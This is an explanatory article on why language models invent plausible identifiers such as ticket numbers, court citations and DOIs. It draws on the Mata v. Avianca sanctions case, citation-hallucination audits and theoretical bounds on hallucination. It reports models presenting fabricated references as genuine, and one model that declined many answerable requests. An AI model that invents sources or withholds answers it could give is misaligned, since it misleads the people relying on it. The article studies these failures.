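# Why language models invent plausible identifiers such as ticket numbers and citations, and how this differs from human error

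## What counts as an invented identifier

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. When a user asks for a specific reference (the number of a support ticket, the citation of a court case, the address of a journal article), the answer sometimes has exactly the right format but points to nothing, or to the wrong thing. Researchers usually call such answers "hallucinations", a loose term for fluent falsehoods of every sort. References are an unusually clear case because an identifier is a string meant to pick out one record, and anyone with access to the records can check whether it does.

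Suppose a company's payments team keeps a tracker, a database that gives every fault a numbered ticket, and the ticket for a certain fault is PAY-4817. A colleague who swaps two digits and writes PAY-4871 has made a near miss, which is a real identifier with a small error in it. Another colleague who writes PAY-4818, the number of the next ticket, has made a mix-up, which is a real identifier for the wrong ticket. A language model that has no access to the tracker and writes PAY-3092 has made a fabrication, which is an identifier presented as genuine with no real record as its source. If the model instead replies that it can't see the tracker, that is an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

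These definitions depend on where the string came from and apply to both people and models. A clerk who makes up a number to get past a required field has fabricated an identifier, while a model that miscopies a digit from a ticket number in its input has made a near miss.

### How a model comes to write a number

Models read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it predicts. The model keeps no separate file of its training documents, so whatever it retains about the world is stored in those weights. In post-training, developers train the model further towards preferred or correct answers, which turns a text predictor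 into something that answers questions.

The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. After "PAY-", nearly all of the probability goes to digits because the format is regular and easy to learn, but the format doesn't favour 4817 over 3092. The procedure doesn't check a record unless someone has connected the model to a search tool. An abstention is a different sequence of tokens, which most naturally begins before "PAY-" is written.

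Recall from weights means answering from what the model stored in training, with no search tool or supplied document. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, reports that factual recall increases with model size and topic frequency. If a company never published the tickets in its private tracker, a model without access to the tracker has nothing to recall. It can abstain, or it can fabricate an answer and be right about once in 10,000 tries.

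### Why the output may not show the kind of error

In the example, the reader knows how each wrong number came about, but someone who finds only the number does not. This matters for nearly all of the evidence on the subject.

If the team has used 4,000 of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers, a number that a model draws at random will belong to a real but unrelated ticket 40% of the time. Anyone who looks it up will probably conclude that the writer confused two tickets, when in fact the model invented the number. A near miss can be misread in the same way, because PAY-4871 may well be a real ticket too.

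The opposite confusion, in which a fabrication looks like a near miss, is rarer, but how rare depends on what the writer knew. If the true ticket number is 4817, changing one digit gives 36 other numbers, and swapping two neighbouring digits gives three more. A random guess from the 10,000 possible numbers would be one of those 39 about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose the model has never seen the true number but has seen a few recent tickets in the conversation, all starting with 48, and picks the last two digits at random. Of the 100 numbers it could produce, 19 are one slip away from the true one, so almost a fifth of its guesses would look like typing errors.

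Studies of invented references meet this difficulty by sorting on something other than the number. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates a reference to a paper that does not exist from a real paper with corrupted details, and *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) draws the same line. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, use four classes. A reference is verifiable if its title matches a real paper and at least one identifier leads to that paper, a partial match if the title is real but no identifier leads there, fabricated if no index holds the title, and declined if the model refused. (The fabricated share ran from 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model.)

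Sorting by title is sensible because a title is itself an identifier. A made-up title of ten words will almost never match a real one, so a title's absence from every index is good evidence that the paper does not exist. PubMed numbers are harder to interpret. Some of the partial matches that Topaz and colleagues found combined the exact title of a real paper with the PubMed number of an unrelated one. A study of cardiovascular fat tissue had the number of an orthodontics paper, and an immunotherapy paper had the number of an economics paper. By the definitions above, these could be mix-ups or fabricated numbers that happened to belong to real papers. The unrelated subjects suggest fabrication, since a person who confuses two papers usually had a reason to consult both.

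A model may also have copied a false reference already in circulation, in which case there was a source, though a bad one. Topaz and colleagues could test this because 50 of their 69 passages had carried a fabricated reference in print. The models' identifiers overlapped with the printed fakes in 0.1% of cases, so the models were mostly making up new ones.

When a reference in a published paper doesn't exist, it can be unclear whether a person or a model produced it. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature*'s news team checked by hand the 100 publications that a screening tool had marked as most suspicious out of more than 4,000. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to point to nothing, and in 22 the references were genuine. The other 13 stayed unresolved, partly because some of the mismatches looked like plausible human errors.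 *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits 111 million references and estimates the models' contribution as the excess of non-existent citations over the level before language models came into use. This is a reasonable way to count invented references, but it doesn't identify which ones a model invented.

### Dense and sparse identifier spaces

A wrong identifier is easier to detect when almost no well-formed strings are assigned to records, because looking it up will usually find nothing. If most well-formed strings are assigned, it will usually match some other record.

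PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, assigns its numbers sequentially, according to the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*, and never reuses them, according to CSULB's *What is PMID?* Most numbers below the latest one therefore lead to a real paper, so an invented PubMed number will tend to look as if the writer confused one paper's number with another's. The National Library of Medicine, which runs the database, has counted more than 36 million citations in it. Even someone who didn't know the latest number and picked at random from all numbers of up to eight digits would hit a real paper about 36% of the time.

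By contrast, only a tiny fraction of possible DOIs, the identifiers that publishers attach to articles, are registered. A DOI has a prefix that belongs to the registrant, a slash, and a suffix that the registrant chooses. The International DOI Foundation's *2 Numbering* sets no limit on the length of either part and allows any printable character. Dublin Core's *International DOI Foundation* puts the number of registered DOIs at over 391 million as of 2025, but ten letters and digits can form about 3.7 quadrillion suffixes. Even if every registered DOI had a suffix of that kind under one prefix, a random guess would succeed only about once in nine million tries. Commit hashes, the labels that the version-control system Git computes for each saved change, use an even smaller fraction of the possible strings. A full hash in Git's long-standing format has 40 characters with 16 possibilities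 for each, so an invented one will in practice never match a real one. Fabricated DOIs and hashes match nothing, and neither do real ones copied with a small error, so only a comparison with the true string can tell the two apart.

The contrast is not quite as neat as that, because a space can be sparse as a whole and dense in places. A DOI suffix can be a sequential number, as the International DOI Foundation's *DOI Suffix* notes, and within such a series a guess has good odds. Three invented papers show the range:

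- Naddaf and Quill reproduce a fake article in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Its DOI begins like those of the journal's real papers and then has two blocks of six digits, which allow a million million combinations. It leads nowhere.
- ChatGPT attributed a non-existent review of medical apps to *JMIR Medical Education* and gave two DOIs for it. Both work, according to the journal's commentary in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, and both open articles on unrelated topics.
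- *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing* reports an invented paper on preserving fertility in boys, with a DOI that ends in "pbc.22492". The DOI belongs to a different article, by other authors, which is also about fertility preservation.

The fertility paper is the hardest to classify. Five random digits in a cancer journal's DOI series would seldom lead to an article on the right subject, so the model may well have reproduced a real article's DOI from its training data and attached it to an article that never existed. If so, the reference combines a fabricated title with a real but misattributed DOI.

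### The "Varghese" citation

The best-documented invented identifier is a case citation from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. The brief his firm filed in March 2023 relied on an invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019).

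The citation gave page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which publishes decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, followed by the court (the Eleventh Circuit, in the south-east) and the year, 2019. The case did not exist, although each part of the citation was valid on its own. The volume has a page 1339 and contains decisions from 2019, and the Eleventh Circuit's decisions appear in the series. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the June 2023 opinion sanctioning the lawyers, P. Kevin Castel identified the case actually printed on that page as *J.D. v. Azar*, a D.C. Circuit decision that begins on page 1291.

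When Castel ordered the lawyers to produce the decision, they filed a text from ChatGPT that had the same texture. Its docket number, 18-13694, is a genuine Eleventh Circuit number and belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. Its three judges are real, though one of them sits on the Fifth Circuit. It also cited further cases that do not exist, and ChatGPT had supplied other invented decisions besides. Castel looked up the addresses:

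| Invented citation | What stands at that page |
|---|---|
| *Varghese*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar*, from p. 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) |
| *Holliday*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, from p. 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) |
| *Gen. Wire Spring*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley*, from p. 709 (4th Cir. 1977) |
| *Hyatt*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders in other cases (11th Cir.) |
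| *Zaunbrecher*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life*, from p. 1269 (11th Cir. 2014) |
| *Zicherman*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, from p. 1235 (11th Cir. 2008) |
| *Miller*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock*, from p. 352 (3d Cir. 1999) |

All seven invented citations point to a volume and page where a real decision is printed. This is unsurprising, because law reports print one decision after another, so almost any page number within a volume falls in some case. The matches in year and court are more surprising. Wherever Castel gives a year for the real decision, it matches the year in the invented citation. The court also matches in four of the seven rows. The Federal Reporter prints decisions from thirteen courts of appeals side by side, so pages picked at random should have produced at most one such match.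 Seven citations from one lawyer's session with a chatbot are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that the model reproduced some strings of volume, page and court more or less whole from real citations in its training text and put new names in front. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI screens references for publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that he calls such composites "Frankenstein" citations.

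The false *Zicherman* citation partly matches a real one. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision about damages under an older air-travel treaty, is at 516 U.S. 217. The false citation keeps the name and the volume number, 516, but changes the reporter, page, court and year. The false citation for a bankruptcy case, *In re BDC 56 LLC*, also keeps the name and volume number. The real case is at 330 F.3d 111, and the false citation puts it at 330 B.R. 466, in the Bankruptcy Reporter. One matching volume number might be luck, but two make it likely that the real citations were a partial source, so these references fall somewhere between a near miss and a fabrication. *Varghese* is more clearly a fabrication. Some of its parts may have come from real citations, but the decision it cites does not exist.

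The people in the case also made citation errors. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT later cited *Varghese* with the year 2009 instead of 2019, and Castel's May 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023) has "A.D. v Azar" where his June opinion has "J.D." Each error changed one character in the citation of a source that the writer had seen.

Three explanations of why models fabricate have serious support. One is that identifiers are arbitrary, so a model can learn their format from many examples but has no pattern for working out which string belongs to a particular record. Another is that training and testing reward right answers but give no more credit for abstaining than for a wrong answer, so guessing is the better policy. A third is that models have an internal signal for whether they have the requested information, and it misfires when a name or topic is familiar but the detail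 is missing. People also disagree about whether human error is comparable. The research-ethics scholar Mohammad Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that fabricated citations are "a whole different problem" from the old inaccuracies, while Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science said that human and machine errors "can often overlap".

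## What models get wrong when they supply a reference from memory

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics using GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. In these reviews, 55% of the GPT-3.5 references and 18% of the GPT-4 references were to works that did not exist. Among the references to real works, 43% of those from GPT-3.5 and 24% of those from GPT-4 contained a substantive error, most often in a number such as the year, volume or page.

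Some much newer models have done worse than that in later tests, partly because the task was harder. A model that writes a literature review can keep to works it knows well, but Topaz and colleagues gave models much less choice. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, such as cardiology and public health, and replaced one reference in each with a placeholder. They then asked 26 models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, for the complete missing reference, with its title, authors, journal, year, and a PubMed number or DOI. None of the models had a search tool, so they all answered from memory.

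Repeated runs with two versions of the prompt gave 24,518 usable responses. Topaz and colleagues searched for every title in four indexes (PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar) and reviewed by hand any that was at least 90% similar to a real one. The responses fell into their four classes as follows:

| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Verifiable (real title, and an identifier that leads to the paper) | 30.9% |
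| Partial match (real title, but no identifier that leads to the paper) | 12.0% |
| Fabricated (title in none of the indexes) | 55.4% |
| Declined | 1.7% |

The 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print had no correct reference for a model to recall. A response was not scored as fabricated if the model declined or named any real paper, even one that didn't support the passage. The models still fabricated a reference in more than half of the responses.

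Models varied widely around this average. Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references and never produced a verifiable one. Among models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest always produced the fewest verifiable references. For example, 2.2% of references from the smaller version of Meta's Llama 4 were verifiable, compared with 36.5% from the larger version.

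The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, which is below the average. About half of those fabrications came from one model, Mistral Small. The other four together fabricated about 24% of their responses.

### How abstention changes the ranking

Claude Opus 4.8, released by Anthropic in May 2026, had the lowest fabricated share of all, at 10.2%. It also declined 52.1% of the time, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. If we leave out the abstentions, 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated, and three other models did better:

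| Model | Verifiable (all responses) | Declined | Fabricated (all responses) | Fabricated (answers only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 2.6% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 0.3% | 18.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 52.1% | 10.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |

A request has a 10.2% chance of ending in an invented reference, but once a model has supplied a reference, the chance that it is invented is 21.3%.

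The table also suggests that Opus 4.8 was not very good at choosing when to decline. If it had declined mainly when it would otherwise have made something up, its remaining answers should have been more reliable than those of Opus 4.6, which almost never declined, but they were slightly less reliable. Opus 4.8 gave verifiable references 43 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6 and fabricated ones only 8 points less often. If the two models know about the same amount, Opus 4.8 gave up roughly five good references for each fabrication it avoided. This is a rough estimate, because that assumption may be wrong and Opus 4.8 supplied only 382 responses. Every model outside the Claude family declined less than 2% of the time.

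### Errors in references to real papers

Topaz and colleagues found that when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% of references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the right first author and invented the other coauthors.

Across all fields, 48.3% of the verifiable references were fully correct, which is 14.9% of all responses. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was fully correct in 54.6% of its responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers at almost the same rate, but it gave the right authors for only 28.7% of them, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.6. Part of that gap may come from how many names each model listed. The scoring gave full credit for a correct first author followed by "et al.", so a model that did this could score better than one that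 listed six names and got the last one wrong.

The pattern may arise because other papers usually cite a work by its first author and year, so a model's training text would contain the first author's name far more often than the coauthors' names. These references are hard to classify as either near misses or fabrications because they combine a title, journal, year and first author from a real record with invented coauthors.

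The high scores for journal and year don't show that models are good with numbers in general, because they exclude references with no working identifier. Those references counted as partial matches, which made up 28% of all responses with a real title. Partial matches include the references with PubMed numbers for orthodontics and economics papers described earlier.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders. Of the 176 references, 35 were fabricated. Among the real references that came with a DOI, the DOI was wrong in 37.8%, which made it the most frequent error. The author list was wrong in 14.9%.

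GPT-4o also gave DOIs for 33 of the 35 fabricated works, and 21 of those DOIs (64%) led to real articles on unrelated subjects. So few possible DOIs are registered that this rate rules out random guessing. The model was probably reproducing DOIs from its training data or guessing within a journal's numbered series.

A model can also abstain often on a single field and, as with Opus 4.8, still be unreliable when it answers. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked to reconstruct the database records of 50 publications left the DOI blank for 38. The 12 DOIs it supplied were all wrong; eight led nowhere and four led to other records.

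### An audit of ten commercial models

Models may do better or worse in fields other than biomedicine. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had ten models from seven developers list papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and artificial intelligence. Naser asked for the most influential papers on a topic in some prompts and for significant advances since 2020 in others, and ran each prompt three times. The study left out the largest systems and those that specialise in reasoning, so most of the models were small or mid-sized.

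The responses contained 69,557 references, which Naser's software checked against three indexes. It classed 41.7% as hallucinated. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. By field, it was lowest for artificial intelligence (26.6%) and highest for structural engineering (50.1%), with biomedicine and climate science close to 40%. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent papers. The rate was 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for influential ones.

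These last two groups' rates, 74.1% and 55.0%, can't average to the overall rate of 41.7%, and Naser does not explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that the total includes another set of prompts, in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list and had little reason to invent any. If so, the rates for individual models also understate how often they fabricate references when they answer from memory.

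Other studies also found effects of age and subject. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 branches of computer science. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025, a year for which most of the models could have had little training data. Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. In every case, the error rate was higher where training data was likely scarcer, but none of these studies varied the data itself, so they can't prove that scarcity is the cause.

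In Naser's study, titles that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that came up in two or three runs. Agreement between different models was an even better sign that a paper existed. Titles that only one model produced were real in 16.5% of cases, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced.

Xu and colleagues also found that real references recur across runs more than invented ones do, and that the most frequent are famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing images. This fits Topaz and colleagues' finding that models almost never repeated the fabrications already in print. A model can recall the same real paper on every run, but what it fabricates tends to differ each time. Checking whether a reference recurs across several runs is therefore an easy but imperfect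 way to test whether it is real.

### How the scoring rule changes the rate

Published fabrication rates range from about 10% to over 90%. Much of that range reflects real differences between models, but some comes from how researchers score references that are partly right.

A model citing a real 2019 paper with two authors might reproduce the title exactly and name the first author correctly, but invent the second author, give the year as 2016, and add a DOI that belongs to something else.

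Xu and colleagues look only at the title and accept anything at least 90% similar to a real one, so they would count this reference as valid. Naser scores each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the words of the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The reference would earn the full 60 points for its title, 7 to 10 for its authors (depending on the measure of overlap) and nothing for its year. Its total of 67 to 70 falls below the 80 points Naser requires for a confirmed match, but it would pass the 65-point cut-off used in a second version of the analysis.

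| Rule | Verdict on the sample reference |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, title only | Valid |
| Naser, at least 65 points | Real |
| Naser, at least 80 points | Hallucinated |
| Topaz and colleagues, four classes | Partial match |
| Topaz and colleagues, every field correct | Incorrect |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 points to 65 reduces the hallucinated share of all the references in Naser's audit from 41.7% to 17.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5's share drops from 56.8% to 22.8%, while GPT-5-mini's only drops from 11.4% to 9.3%, so the gap between the best and worst models also shrinks. The lower cut-off is better for counting papers that do not exist, because when Naser had another model look up 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it classified 71 of them as real papers. By the definitions used here, most of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated are therefore real references with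 errors in them.

DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in all three studies, which helps to separate the effect of scoring from the effect of the task. Its fabrication rate was 14.2% in the test by Xu and colleagues. In Naser's audit it was 28.9% at the strict cut-off and 14.0% at the lenient one, so the scoring rule could account for nearly all of the difference between those two studies. In the test by Topaz and colleagues it was 43.9%, but they also judged fabrication by the title alone and used the same 90% threshold, so the rule can't explain that increase. A more likely reason is that a model can answer a request for papers on a broad topic with famous ones, but has fewer to choose from when it must fill a gap in a particular biomedical passage.

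The model that invents fewer references in one test may invent more in another, so a ranking from a single test is a poor guide to other tasks. In Naser's audit, GPT-4o-mini had a lower fabrication rate than Claude Haiku 4.5 at both cut-offs. In the biomedical test, however, GPT-4o-mini fabricated 83.4% of its responses and Haiku 4.5 fabricated 32.7%.

### The condition with no request for citations

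All of the rates so far come from prompts that ask for references. Naser added a control condition to test whether models also invent references when nobody asks for any. The models explained the same topics in their own words, and the software found no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that citation hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic".

The wording of the control prompts undermines this conclusion. They told the models "do not provide citations or list specific papers", rather than just leaving out the request for references, and the accompanying instructions repeated the ban. The result therefore shows that ten models followed an instruction not to cite, but not what they do in the ordinary case, when a user asks a question without mentioning citations. The software also applied stricter criteria for recognising a citation in this condition than in the others,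 so it could have missed an informal mention of an author and a year.

*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* comes closer to a fair test, though it is small. It compares 36 academic-style documents that four systems, including ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, wrote under different citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims than to fabricated citations. This is consistent with a weaker version of Naser's conclusion, that demanding references makes fabrication more common but is not its only cause.

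### Limits of these tests

The prompts in the main studies were demanding. Topaz and colleagues asked for every bibliographic field and an identifier, and acknowledge that rates in natural use may differ. Naser told the models, in the same instruction, to list at least eight papers and to cite only those they were confident existed. A model that can recall only five papers on a topic can't do both. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, but it also gave far fewer references than most of the other models (3,555, against 8,952 for one version of Llama 4), so its low rate may be partly due to stopping early.

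A title that is missing from the indexes may still belong to a real paper. This seems to be a minor problem for references that come straight from a model. Xu and colleagues checked 400 rejected references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid. Wrongly rejecting real papers is a much larger problem in audits of published papers, where software must first extract the references from a PDF. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) could not trace 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers, but attributes 78.5% of those failures to real papers whose details were garbled during extraction.

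The biggest limit is the lack of search tools, which many people now use when they ask a model for references. Models still make many errors with search. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, three models with web search received the title and first author of 931 papers and had to produce the full entry for each. They filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct.

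Accuracy in that test was also 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. The paper takes this as evidence that the models still relied heavily on what they had stored in training. But recent papers are also harder for a search engine to find, so failed searches may explain part of the drop. In one common pattern of error, the author, title and venue were all wrong together, as happens when a model returns the entry for another paper. If the other paper is real, the model has mixed up two papers rather than invented one, despite having a search tool.

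## The view that identifiers have no pattern to learn

The first explanation is statistical. On this view, a model that predicts text well will fabricate identifiers because their format is predictable but their content is arbitrary.

### The digits of a ticket number

Take the payments team's tracker again, and a model that trained on tickets from many other trackers but never on this one. A user describes the fault and asks for its number, and the model has started to give one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each digit is a separate token. The model's probabilities might then look like this:

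| Next token | Model's prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | PAY | 99.9% |
| Separator | A hyphen | 99.9% |
| Each of four digits | Any digit from 0 to 9 | About 10% for each digit |
| End of the number | No fifth digit | 99.9% |

Almost every answer has the right format, because the three high probabilities multiply to 99.7%. The answer is right one time in 10,000, which is the product of the probabilities of the four digits.

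The way the software picks tokens changes which number the user sees but not how often it is right. If the software samples each token in proportion to its probability, five attempts will almost certainly give five different numbers. If it always takes the most likely token, a digit with a probability of 11% beats nine others at just under 10%, and the user gets the same number every time. The repeated number looks memorized, but it is no more likely to be right than a random one if those small differences in probability only reflect which digits are common in other trackers.

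Checking whether a reference recurs across several runs is therefore informative only when the software samples. Even then, invented references recur more often than random digits would. In the runs that Xu and colleagues compared, their stability averaged 0.23, against 0.58 for real references. Titles are more predictable than digits because they use a field's standard vocabulary, so a model can invent the same title twice.

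The model in the example is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. It gives PAY-3092 a probability of one in 10,000, and ticket numbers with that probability are right one time in 10,000. But the user sees only "PAY-3092", not the probability.

### The bound for arbitrary facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that something similar happens to any calibrated model, even if its training text contains no errors. The result covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication date of *The Shining* as an example, since no rule determines that the novel came out in 1977. Systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow from rules, so a model can get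 them right without having seen them.

The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is 20%. (The formal definition divides by all 1,000 statements, so a famous birthday that appears 50 times counts 50 times in the denominator.)

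The singleton rate estimates how often a new statement will contain a fact that is missing from the training data. If we remove one of the 1,000 statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain the same fact. A new statement from the same source would be compared with 1,000 statements instead of 999, which makes little difference, so the chance that its birthday is missing is also about 20%. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians have used since the 1950s.

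Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if, when we group statements to which it gives similar probabilities, each group makes up about the same share of the model's output as of real text. About 20% of real birthday statements give those unseen birthdays, so about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements have to be new as well. But the model can't distinguish the true new statements from the false ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

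The full result has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents, the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The term before it depends on how many false statements there are for each true one. For a four-digit ticket number it is 300 ÷ 9,999, or 3 points. For birthdays it is 300 ÷ 364, or 82 points, so at this level of confidence the 2024 bound gives no useful figure for birthdays at all. The later theorem described below corrects this.

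Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. The model memorises every fact in its training data and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all other statements. So the singleton rate is close to the best lower bound that anyone could prove without further assumptions.

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training text is all true, and that false statements far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. A weaker form of the bound drops part of this last assumption, but *Innovation* (2026) explains that its error term grows with the size of the training data until the bound becomes trivial.

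### From writing an answer to judging one

The 2024 proof leaves out prompts and abstentions, which matter a great deal when someone asks a chatbot for a ticket number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. They did so by comparing two tasks, writing a valid output and judging whether a given output is valid. A model that can't judge validity will also make errors when it writes, and they proved that

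err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

In a small example, ten faults each have one true ticket number out of 10,000. Of the 100,000 possible pairs of fault and number, ten are true and the other 99,990 form E, the set of errors. The ten true pairs and "I don't know" form V, the set of valid outputs. Real text mentions the ten faults equally often and never includes "I don't know", but the model's training sample happens to include only eight of the faults. The model always gives the true number for those eight and produces a random number for the other two.

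The term err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors. The model guesses 20% of the time and is nearly always wrong when it does, so err is just under 0.2.

The term err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are statements from real text and half are random errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which here is 1 in 99,990. It gives each of the eight memorised pairs a probability of 10%, so it accepts them. For each of the other two faults, it spreads 10% evenly over 10,000 numbers, so each number gets 1 in 100,000, just below the threshold. It therefore rejects the two true pairs it never saw. These make up a fifth of the real half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1.

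The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Both rates are 80% here, so δ is 0.

Now suppose that developers train the model to reply "I don't know" about the two faults it never saw:

| Quantity | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 2·err_iiv | 0.2 | 0.2 |
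| Valid outputs ÷ errors | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| δ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lower bound on err | 0.1999 | About 0 |
| Actual err | 0.19998 | 0 |

The abstaining model makes no errors, but it is no longer calibrated, because it now accepts all of its own outputs and only 80% of real text.

The proof handles accepted and rejected statements separately. Each false statement that the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| of appearing in its output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so these statements add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Some rejected statements are true and occur in real text, and a calibrated model has to produce rejected statements about as often as they occur there. Each one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and the rest must be errors.

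Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards better predictions. If a model gave its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

For arbitrary facts, they derive a new version of the singleton bound:

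err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to a question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays the second term is 2 ÷ 364, or about half a percentage point, instead of 82 points. The third term is half a point with a billion examples, but almost 12 points with a million. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model (one with pretraining only) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum of about 19%.

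### How far the theorems reach

These rates are averages over questions asked as often as they appear in the training data. A user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect an error rate above 20%, and one who asks about Einstein almost no errors.

The theorems also don't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could abstain on everything else and never hallucinate. Their bound applies in full only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated but also less prone to error, like the abstaining model above.

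The theorems do not cover tickets in a private tracker. The singleton rate estimates how often facts from the same source as the training data will be new. Nobody published the private tickets, so they are not part of that source, and a singleton rate of zero for public tickets would not be evidence about them. But the underlying reason for error is even stronger for private tickets, because the model has no information about any of the answers. Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination when prompts differ from the training data.

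Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as far because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, rose too.

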